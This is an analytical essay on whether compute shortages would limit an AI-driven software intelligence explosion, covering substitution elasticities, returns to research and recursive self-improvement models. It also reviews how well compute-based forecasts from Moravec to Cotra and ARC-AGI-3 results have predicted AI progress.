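The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists often report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.4 this is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so no number of researchers could make progress more than 5.7 times as fast. For ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress only tenfold.

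| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

With ten times today's labour, progress would be 2.4 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0. With a million times the labour, it would be 5.6 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 1,000 times as fast at ρ = 0. A laboratory could therefore grow its research staff tenfold and still learn little about which value is right.

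### What four laboratories' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. They had 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. If a company minimises its costs, then

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

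where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company with σ = 1 would double its compute per worker, and a company with σ = 0 would not change it. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute per worker would rise about sixfold. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily, so a laboratory with plenty of automated researchers could manage with few chips.

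They then counted experiments instead of raw compute, on the theory that researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models. The number of such experiments is

E = x × K/T

where T is the compute for training frontier models and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier's size are good enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

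The result reverses because the largest training runs grew much faster than the price of compute fell. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and a company's largest run grows 1,000-fold. The company needs 1,000 times as much compute per researcher to keep running the same number of frontier-sized experiments per researcher. This implies σ = 3 if the input is measured in compute, because a tenfold fall in price has led to a thousandfold increase in use per researcher. It implies σ = 0 if the input is measured in experiments, because the company still buys as many per researcher even though each one costs 100 times as much.

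Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The higher estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would put a ceiling on progress, but only at roughly 300 times today's pace.

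### Do improvements get harder to find too quickly?

Abundant labour isn't enough for an explosion, because each improvement to AI software tends to be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next needs six papers, which take two researchers three months. The one after that needs 18, which take four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months.

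The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress from automated research speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson draw on estimates that include 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for image recognition. Their best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips because past researchers had more compute to work with every year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same concern about growing compute.

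Whitfill and Wu work out how r combines with σ when compute is fixed and AI can do everything a human researcher can. In the table, w is the weight on compute, which was ½ in the examples above.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − w) × r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | Progress has to accelerate even with a constant research effort |

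They consider the condition for σ below 1 fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. But a shortage of compute still slows progress at σ = 1, where there is no limit to what extra labour can achieve. If labour and compute have equal weights, an explosion requires r to be above 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's reduced range.

Researchers' answers imply inconsistent weights on compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, cites interviews in which AI researchers expected their progress to be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. At σ = 1 this implies a weight of about 0.22, since 0.1^0.22 is about 0.6, and r would only have to exceed 1.3. But OpenAI's survey about coding agents suggests that losing 40% of headcount is as bad as losing 30% of compute. If so,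 the weight is about 0.59, and r has to exceed 2.4.

### The arguments for a low ceiling and a high one

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that automated research could not go far without more compute. They pointed out that inputs are complements in much of the economy and cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, they thought, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself.

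Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepts that the objection is powerful because machine learning relies on experiments, better planning can save only so much compute, and later ideas take more experiments to find. Once researchers had made their experiments as efficient as possible, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

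But he doubts that factories are a good guide to how soon this would happen. Estimates like the one for manufacturing often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, but automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And a laboratory can shift to work that needs few experiments, such as improving prompts or software for agents, so progress might continue if even one such route stayed open.

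Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson points out that the number of these large experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against σ = 0, but weaker evidence that progress would continue on fixed chips, since the largest runs were growing throughout those years and some algorithms help mainly at large scale.

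Davidson also finds the ceiling of 5.7 implausibly low. It would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress even sixfold. He thinks they could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and optimise every program the laboratory runs. He therefore places ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would allow the early stages of an explosion but might stop the later ones. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

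The argument about ceilings depends on guesses about how hypothetical AI researchers would affect progress. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey that asked five AI researchers to imagine replacing each colleague with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labour. The researchers' estimates of the overall effect implied that software progress would be about ten times as fast, which fits ρ = −0.2. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up, which fits a ρ close to 0.

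Davidson and Houlden assume σ = 1 in their simulations. They find about a 60% chance that AI which fully automates AI research would compress at least three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten years into one. A hard limit on what labour can do without more compute would probably lower both figures. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees errors in both directions in such forecasts. Some analyses underestimated past software progress, which makes an explosion look too unlikely. They also left out algorithms that work well only at large scale, which makes it look too likely.

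### How much more productive does each new model have to make research?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors avoid having to choose a value of σ. They ask how much one step in AI capability adds to research effort, whatever mixture of labour and compute produces the gain. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × u × c > 1

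Here r is the return to research, as before. The uplift u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and c is the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one natural-log unit). A shortage of experimental compute would lower u, because better models would add less to research.

Cunningham and his co-authors take c to be 6.5 from Epoch AI's data. They set r to 1 because software efficiency and the inputs to research had each roughly tripled every year. The condition is then u > 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. At this rate the loop barely sustains itself. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and 4.5 increases of 15% roughly double the research effort, which is enough to double efficiency again.

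They estimate that the uplift has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no conclusive benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and 16 increases of 9% compound to about a fourfold gain. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and because their labour is only one of the inputs to research.

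The uplift seems to be rising. Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold gain by October 2026. If the best models had improved by the usual 14 points a year since February 2025, that would be a gain of about 11% per point, though such reports are very weak evidence.

The threshold is as uncertain as the uplift, because it depends on how fast software has been improving. Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%. Anthropic may already have passed that level. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, a rate that Cunningham and his co-authors cite for pretraining at frontier scale, the threshold is about 18%. Research inputs may also have begun to grow faster as laboratories run more coding agents, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably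 not happening now but could begin soon.

They hold compute and data fixed in this calculation. In practice, better AI brings in revenue that buys more of both, so a laboratory's shortage of chips could ease as its models improve. They expect this feedback loop to be slower than the one through software alone.

### Why both capability and efficiency have to improve

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that treat research labour as a single quantity. Under such models, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks.

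An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster but still has to wait for people to do theirs, much as Amdahl's law predicts. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to do all of it, so the number of automated researchers never grows.

The condition for efficiency is

r_E = g_ν / g_R > 1

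where g_ν is the yearly growth rate of efficiency and g_R that of research inputs, both on a natural-logarithm scale. Tadepalli's central values are 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, and 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Their ratio is 1.07, barely enough.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The condition is

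r_C = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R) > 1

Here g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, 1.93, and s is the share of that growth due to software, 0.46. The constant k describes how quickly the amount of remaining work falls as tasks get longer. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks is σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The result is about 3.5, well above the threshold.

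All these values are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80%, so it is more likely to be the limit. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other values combined. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

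In this model, "compute" means only the chips that run automated researchers. Tadepalli leaves out experimental and training compute, so the simulations show only whether AI labour could sustain an acceleration if compute for experiments never ran short. The growth rate of research inputs also counts only staff. If inputs instead tripled each year, as Cunningham and his co-authors assume, r_E would be about 0.84 and progress would slow down.

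### Can automated researchers learn enough from small experiments?

A laboratory short of chips could try to learn more from small runs. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this kind of skill raises x, the allowance for smaller runs. A one-off increase in x doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, so automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

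Pilot runs that use little compute can be a good guide to which experiments are promising. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes an agent that picks the more promising of several proposed experiments, often by running simplified versions of them. It chose correctly 78.5% of the time with a limit of five minutes, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. A 48-fold increase in the time limit therefore improved accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points.

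Results from small models are less reliable for some questions than for others. *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends spreading a compute budget over runs of several sizes to minimise the expected error at the size that matters. According to the paper, researchers can already test changes to a model's design this way if they are careful, but not yet changes to its training data. If much of AI progress comes from better data, this is a serious limitation.

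Agents have also been poor at deciding which experiments to run. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents could divide a compute budget among test models with 51 million to 345 million parameters. Most did worse than they had without this choice. GPT-5.4 used little of its budget and was the only one to improve, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and did worse. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex much faster chips for writing research papers, but the papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

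METR found a similar limit when agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, according to Cunningham and his co-authors. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but the gains nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed.

Compute was evidently not what limited these agents, because they could not make good use of what they had. Stronger models have come out since, and better judgement would let them get more from each chip. It would also give them more ideas worth testing at full scale, and a shortage of chips would then begin to matter.

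### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest this and two cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could vary the number of AI agents instead of people, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

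The manager survey would probably not be precise enough to distinguish between plausible values of ρ. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the labour speeds up progress by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is 0, and nobody can guess accurately enough to tell these apart. The difference is much larger for a hundredfold increase in labour, which would make progress 3.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 10 times as fast if ρ is 0. A laboratory can test an increase that large by running 100 times as many agents, though it could not hire 100 times as many people.

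*RSIGym* (2026) offers a small-scale setting for such tests. A research agent gets a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and decides how to spend it. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. Repeating a task at several budgets with different numbers of agents would show how far extra labour makes up for lost compute, at least for small models.

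Laboratories could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and his co-authors ask them to disclose the training compute of models released since 2024 and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. They also want measurements of software efficiency at several scales, which would show how much of that efficiency depends on growing compute. Tadepalli thinks the most valuable number is the rate of efficiency progress in frontier models.

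More data may not make the two sides agree. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how AI research works, which lead people to interpret the same evidence differently. For example, a rise in measured efficiency could come from automated researchers or from larger training runs. A laboratory could distinguish between these explanations by holding one research group's experimental compute constant for a year, giving the group many more AI agents, and then testing its best ideas in a full-sized run.

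## How well can AI progress be forecast from compute and data?

Researchers have based forecasts of human-level AI on computing power since the 1970s. They estimate how much computation it requires and predict that it will arrive when people can afford that much. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Moravec's estimates of the brain

AI laboratories in the 1970s mostly used PDP-10 computers, which ran just under a million instructions a second. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with human vision. The eye takes in about ten images a second, and he assumed the brain performs about 1,000 simple operations on each, such as finding edges. A PDP-10 needed about 160 seconds for one such operation on a million-pixel image, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec blamed this gap for much of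 AI's disappointing progress. He compared AI researchers to aircraft designers with weak engines, and argued that almost anything flies with enough power. He thought a decade of progress in electronics could close the gap.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas of the time were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough, but granted that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

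Moravec repeated the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up an estimate for the retina gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec expected home computers to reach this speed before 2030. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also starts from the brain's processing power and argues that superhuman AI will arrive by about 2033.

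Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024 and can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 10^14 operations a second cost about $3,000. The H100's low-precision multiplications are easier than the general-purpose instructions he counted, but he was forecasting a quarter of a century ahead. He also expected companies to train AI on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machines that would run it, then copy the result. Such a supercomputer would perform about 3.2 × 10^24 operations in a year, close to what DeepSeek used to train V3. The match is partly luck, since he didn't say how long training would take.

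He was also roughly right about the order in which AI would gain abilities. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising water gradually floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement and social skills on the peaks. Robots still can't do most housework, but AI has now gone far beyond the foothills in mathematics. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

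Moravec's earlier dates were much worse. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first estimated that human-level AI would need 10^12 operations a second, and thought an Apollo-scale programme could build such a machine in ten years. Nobody funded one, and AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions a second until 1990. By 1998, the largest supercomputers exceeded his first estimate, but human-level AI had still not arrived. This suggests that the estimate was too low or that researchers lacked the right methods, but they also had little access to those machines, which were mostly used for nuclear weapons work and codebreaking.

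McCarthy's billionfold increase would take a PDP-10 to about 10^15 operations a second, the top speed of a single H100. Nobody has built human-level AI by running the main methods of 1976 on modern chips, so he was right to doubt that computing power alone would be enough. But he was probably wrong to expect existing computers to suffice. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963, but its abilities became clear only on hardware far faster than what existed in 1976.

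In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that Moravec's best examples, chess and the recognition of images and speech, were problems many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing power. Those researchers thought their own fields were limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster chips might not fix.

Moravec answered with a simple model. A thousand researchers each have a computer that runs 100 million instructions a second, AI requires a million times that speed, and the cost of computing halves every year. They succeed after about 20 years. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of the rest saves only one year, and only if the remaining 500 can make all the same discoveries. Moravec doubted that ten researchers with supercomputers could do enough trial and error. Hanson replied that the model needed a production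 function relating progress to researchers and machines. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate one 27 years later.

### Knowledge from the web

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argued that programs could learn from the web the knowledge that people had struggled to write down as rules. They noted that an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages. They advised researchers to use unlabelled text, which is far more plentiful than labelled examples, and thought memorising was a good policy for a program with enough data.

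Halevy and his co-authors did not predict when learning from unlabelled text would succeed, but language models have since confirmed their advice to use it. Their evidence also shows how little data can do by itself. By 2006, Google had counted the word sequences in a trillion words of web text, or about 1.25 trillion tokens. That is nearly as much as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Researchers therefore had enough text for such a model 16 years earlier, but they lacked the chips and the Transformer. Halevy and his co-authors acknowledged that nobody knew how to extract a complete model of language from the text. They recommended models that grow with the data, such as tables of counts, whereas today's language models have a fixed number of parameters.

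### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues from the history of AI that general methods which can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, because computing keeps getting much cheaper. Researchers tend to miss this because a typical project is too short for the change in computing power to matter. Building in knowledge of chess or speech helps at first, but the gains level off and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computing power later.

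Sutton's examples include chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go, where search and self-play succeeded about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods began in the 1970s to beat systems hand-built from knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He says search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

The rule predicts what kind of method will win, but not when. Language models broadly fit it, since a general method with enormous compute replaced hand-written grammars, but they also depend on a huge amount of human knowledge in the form of text. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Developers have moved in that direction with reinforcement learning, although they still pay experts to write many of the tasks.

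Sutton's rule also helps less in choosing between general methods. LSTMs and Transformers both learn from data and improve with compute, but in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments the Transformer improved faster. A laboratory that had followed the rule with LSTMs would have needed far more chips to match the Transformer.

### How an anchor forecast gives a date

Moravec had mostly estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level AI. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train one. She called her comparisons with nature "biological anchors". The brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a person who learns for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, uses about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed about 10^41 operations. She gave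 the most weight to estimates in between, from roughly 10^30 to 10^36, which were based on the size of the brain and the amount of data neural networks need.

To turn a requirement into a date, a forecaster divides the remaining gap by the rate of progress:

years = log₁₀(R/C) / (g + s)

R is the compute required with today's methods, and C is the compute used in today's largest training run. g is the yearly growth in compute and s is the yearly gain from software, both in factors of ten.

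Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, roughly where the trend would put it in late 2026, and a future model would need 10^30 FLOP with the same software. Epoch AI finds that training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.70 factors of ten. If software efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, that adds 0.43, for a total of 1.13. Closing the gap of three factors of ten would then take 3/1.13 years, or a little over two and a half. If spending on the largest run stopped growing, its compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which improves 49% a year.

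| Growth in training compute | Gain from software | Date for 10^30 FLOP | Delay if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 2.7-fold a year | Mid-2029 | 11 months |
| Fivefold a year | 1.6-fold a year | Early 2030 | 13 months |
| 1.49-fold a year (flat spending) | 2.7-fold a year | Late 2031 | 20 months |
| 1.49-fold a year (flat spending) | 1.6-fold a year | Late 2034 | 32 months |

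When inputs grow quickly, a tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the forecast date by only about a year. Moravec could raise his requirement from 10^13 to 10^14 without moving his date much, both for this reason and because computing costs had begun to fall faster. But estimates of the requirement can be wrong by far more than a factor of ten. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, a gap that takes 15 years to cross at the fastest growth rate in the table and 45 at the slowest.

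Fast growth in spending must also end eventually. After that, each remaining tenfold increase in compute takes longer, so forecasts of this kind give success a higher probability in the next few years than in any later period of the same length.

Cotra's median date for AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. It is too early to judge those dates, but some of her assumptions can be tested. Her lowest anchor was the 10^24 operations of a human lifetime. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, and it has had nothing like the effect of the Industrial Revolution, so that anchor was too low, as she had suspected. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Even at the slowest rate estimated in recent studies, a 1.6-fold gain a year, it halves every 18 months.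 Over six years, her assumption gives a gain of about fivefold, compared with 17-fold at that rate and nearly 400-fold at 2.7-fold a year.

An anchor forecast can also go wrong because it assumes that some known method would produce the AI in question, given enough compute. If no such method exists yet, the formula still gives a date, and a better estimate of R would not fix the error.

### How capability has followed inputs lately

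Anchor forecasts skip everything between today's models and human-level AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index lets forecasters check progress along the way. Like Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, it puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, with C for a model's capability and D for a benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a describes how sharply the score rises on that benchmark. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

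The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A forecaster who then expected progress of 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, would have predicted a gain of 13 points by November 2026. The best models gained 30 points, or 14 a year. The forecast would have been 17 points too low, which is nearly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Faster growth in pretraining compute can't explain the difference, since GPT-5's pretraining compute fell well below the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nevertheless argues that reasoning models fit a forecast based on compute, because many researchers had expected models to need better ways of using inference, and reinforcement learning for reasoning began to work once pretrained models were good enough. Epoch AI also thinks that the most important algorithms, including the Transformer, matter mainly because they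 let developers use more compute. This account plausibly explains why reasoning models arrived when they did, but nobody could have predicted the date from compute trends, and Epoch AI agrees that breakthroughs are hard to predict.

Epoch AI keeps its forecasts modest by extrapolating only benchmarks on which models have already begun to improve. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. It also expects that by then AI will write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures in biology. It does not forecast when AI will match people at every mental task.

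Extrapolating existing trends misses abilities that have not started to improve. Epoch AI cited proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which scaling had brought little progress. Within about a year, AI systems were regularly producing such proofs, so a forecast based only on existing trends proved far too cautious.

### The argument that ideas are missing

Several prominent researchers think more compute and data will not be enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that an "age of scaling" was giving way to an age of research. He did not expect a hundredfold increase in scale to transform AI by itself, because models generalise much worse than people do.

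Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that models need to learn how the physical world works by observing it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yet the child can clear a table, which a robot that has learned from text can't do. LeCun concludes that models need a different kind of data and a different way of learning from it.

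François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. On this view, a model that does well after training on millions of similar tasks may have shown little intelligence. Hooker adds that available hardware can keep researchers from exploring better ideas, and that compute is a poor guide to ability because some recent small models outperform much larger old ones.

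Together, these arguments make it very hard to forecast AI progress from compute and data. Scaling laws describe how a particular method performs as its inputs grow. Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curves, for example, levelled off at different heights for different training recipes. If today's methods can't learn efficiently from a few examples, growth in inputs may mostly improve what models already do well. Forecasters can't tell from the number of chips and tokens how many new ideas are still needed or when someone will have them.

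Supporters of scaling can reply that researchers have tended to find useful ideas once they had enough compute to test them. The historical support for this is strong, but it does not guarantee that researchers will find the next idea on time.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can handle unfamiliar tasks. A model enters a simple game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best score among leading models was 0.37%.

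The score for each level compares the model's number of actions with that of the second-best of ten first-time human players:

score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that finished every level with five times as many actions as the human would score 4%, while one that used 1.2 times as many would score 69%. Steady improvement in efficiency can therefore look like a sudden leap.

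| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In July, the newsletter writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the trend would bring models close to the maximum by the end of the year. That is roughly what happened, though he was extending a trend in scores, not compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows less than threefold in eight months, which seems too little to take models from below 1% to 70%. Reinforcement-learning compute may have grown much faster, and developers may have trained on similar games, but they have not published the figures needed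 to check.

Better memory handling raised the same model's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, while OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older material. Chollet accepted general settings like these as long as they were available to all customers and not designed for the test.

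More inference also helped. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on the standard setup at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest. The highest setting cost $26,000, compared with $48,000 at medium, because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapted setup, which kept the model's earlier reasoning, it scored at least 98% at both settings, so keeping that reasoning raised the score more than increasing the reasoning effort did.

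ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game as compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning. This partly supports both Chollet and Sutton. The model succeeded by forming abstract rules from a little experience, the ability Chollet had said was lacking, but it apparently acquired that ability through training rather than having it built in by researchers. Strategies that people built in had failed to transfer to unfamiliar games. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made setup scored 97.1% on a game the setup's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

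Small teams have provided the best evidence that ideas matter. In a contest that required programs to run offline, Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Such programs can still benefit from the compute that other developers used for pretraining.

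Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) avoids that complication. Its model had 75 million parameters and no pretraining on web text. Researchers designed it around the structure of the puzzles, then trained and tested it in a little over four hours on one H100, which would cost less than $15 to rent for that long. But it solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Ideas tailored to one kind of problem can save a lot of compute, but they seem to help much less when the problem gets harder.

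The rise on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably needed both new ideas and more compute. It also shows how hard it is to forecast progress from what models cannot yet do. Sceptics were right in March that models could not handle unfamiliar games, but they could not tell from this whether the weakness would last eight months or ten years. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

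### When capability is not the limit

Even an accurate forecast of AI capabilities may be of little help in predicting when AI will change medicine, law or the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

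They dispute the view that superintelligence would remove every practical obstacle and transform society by itself. One example is the claim that AI will soon cure most diseases. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Epoch AI agrees about the near term, and notes that any drug approved by 2030 under current procedures is probably already in development.

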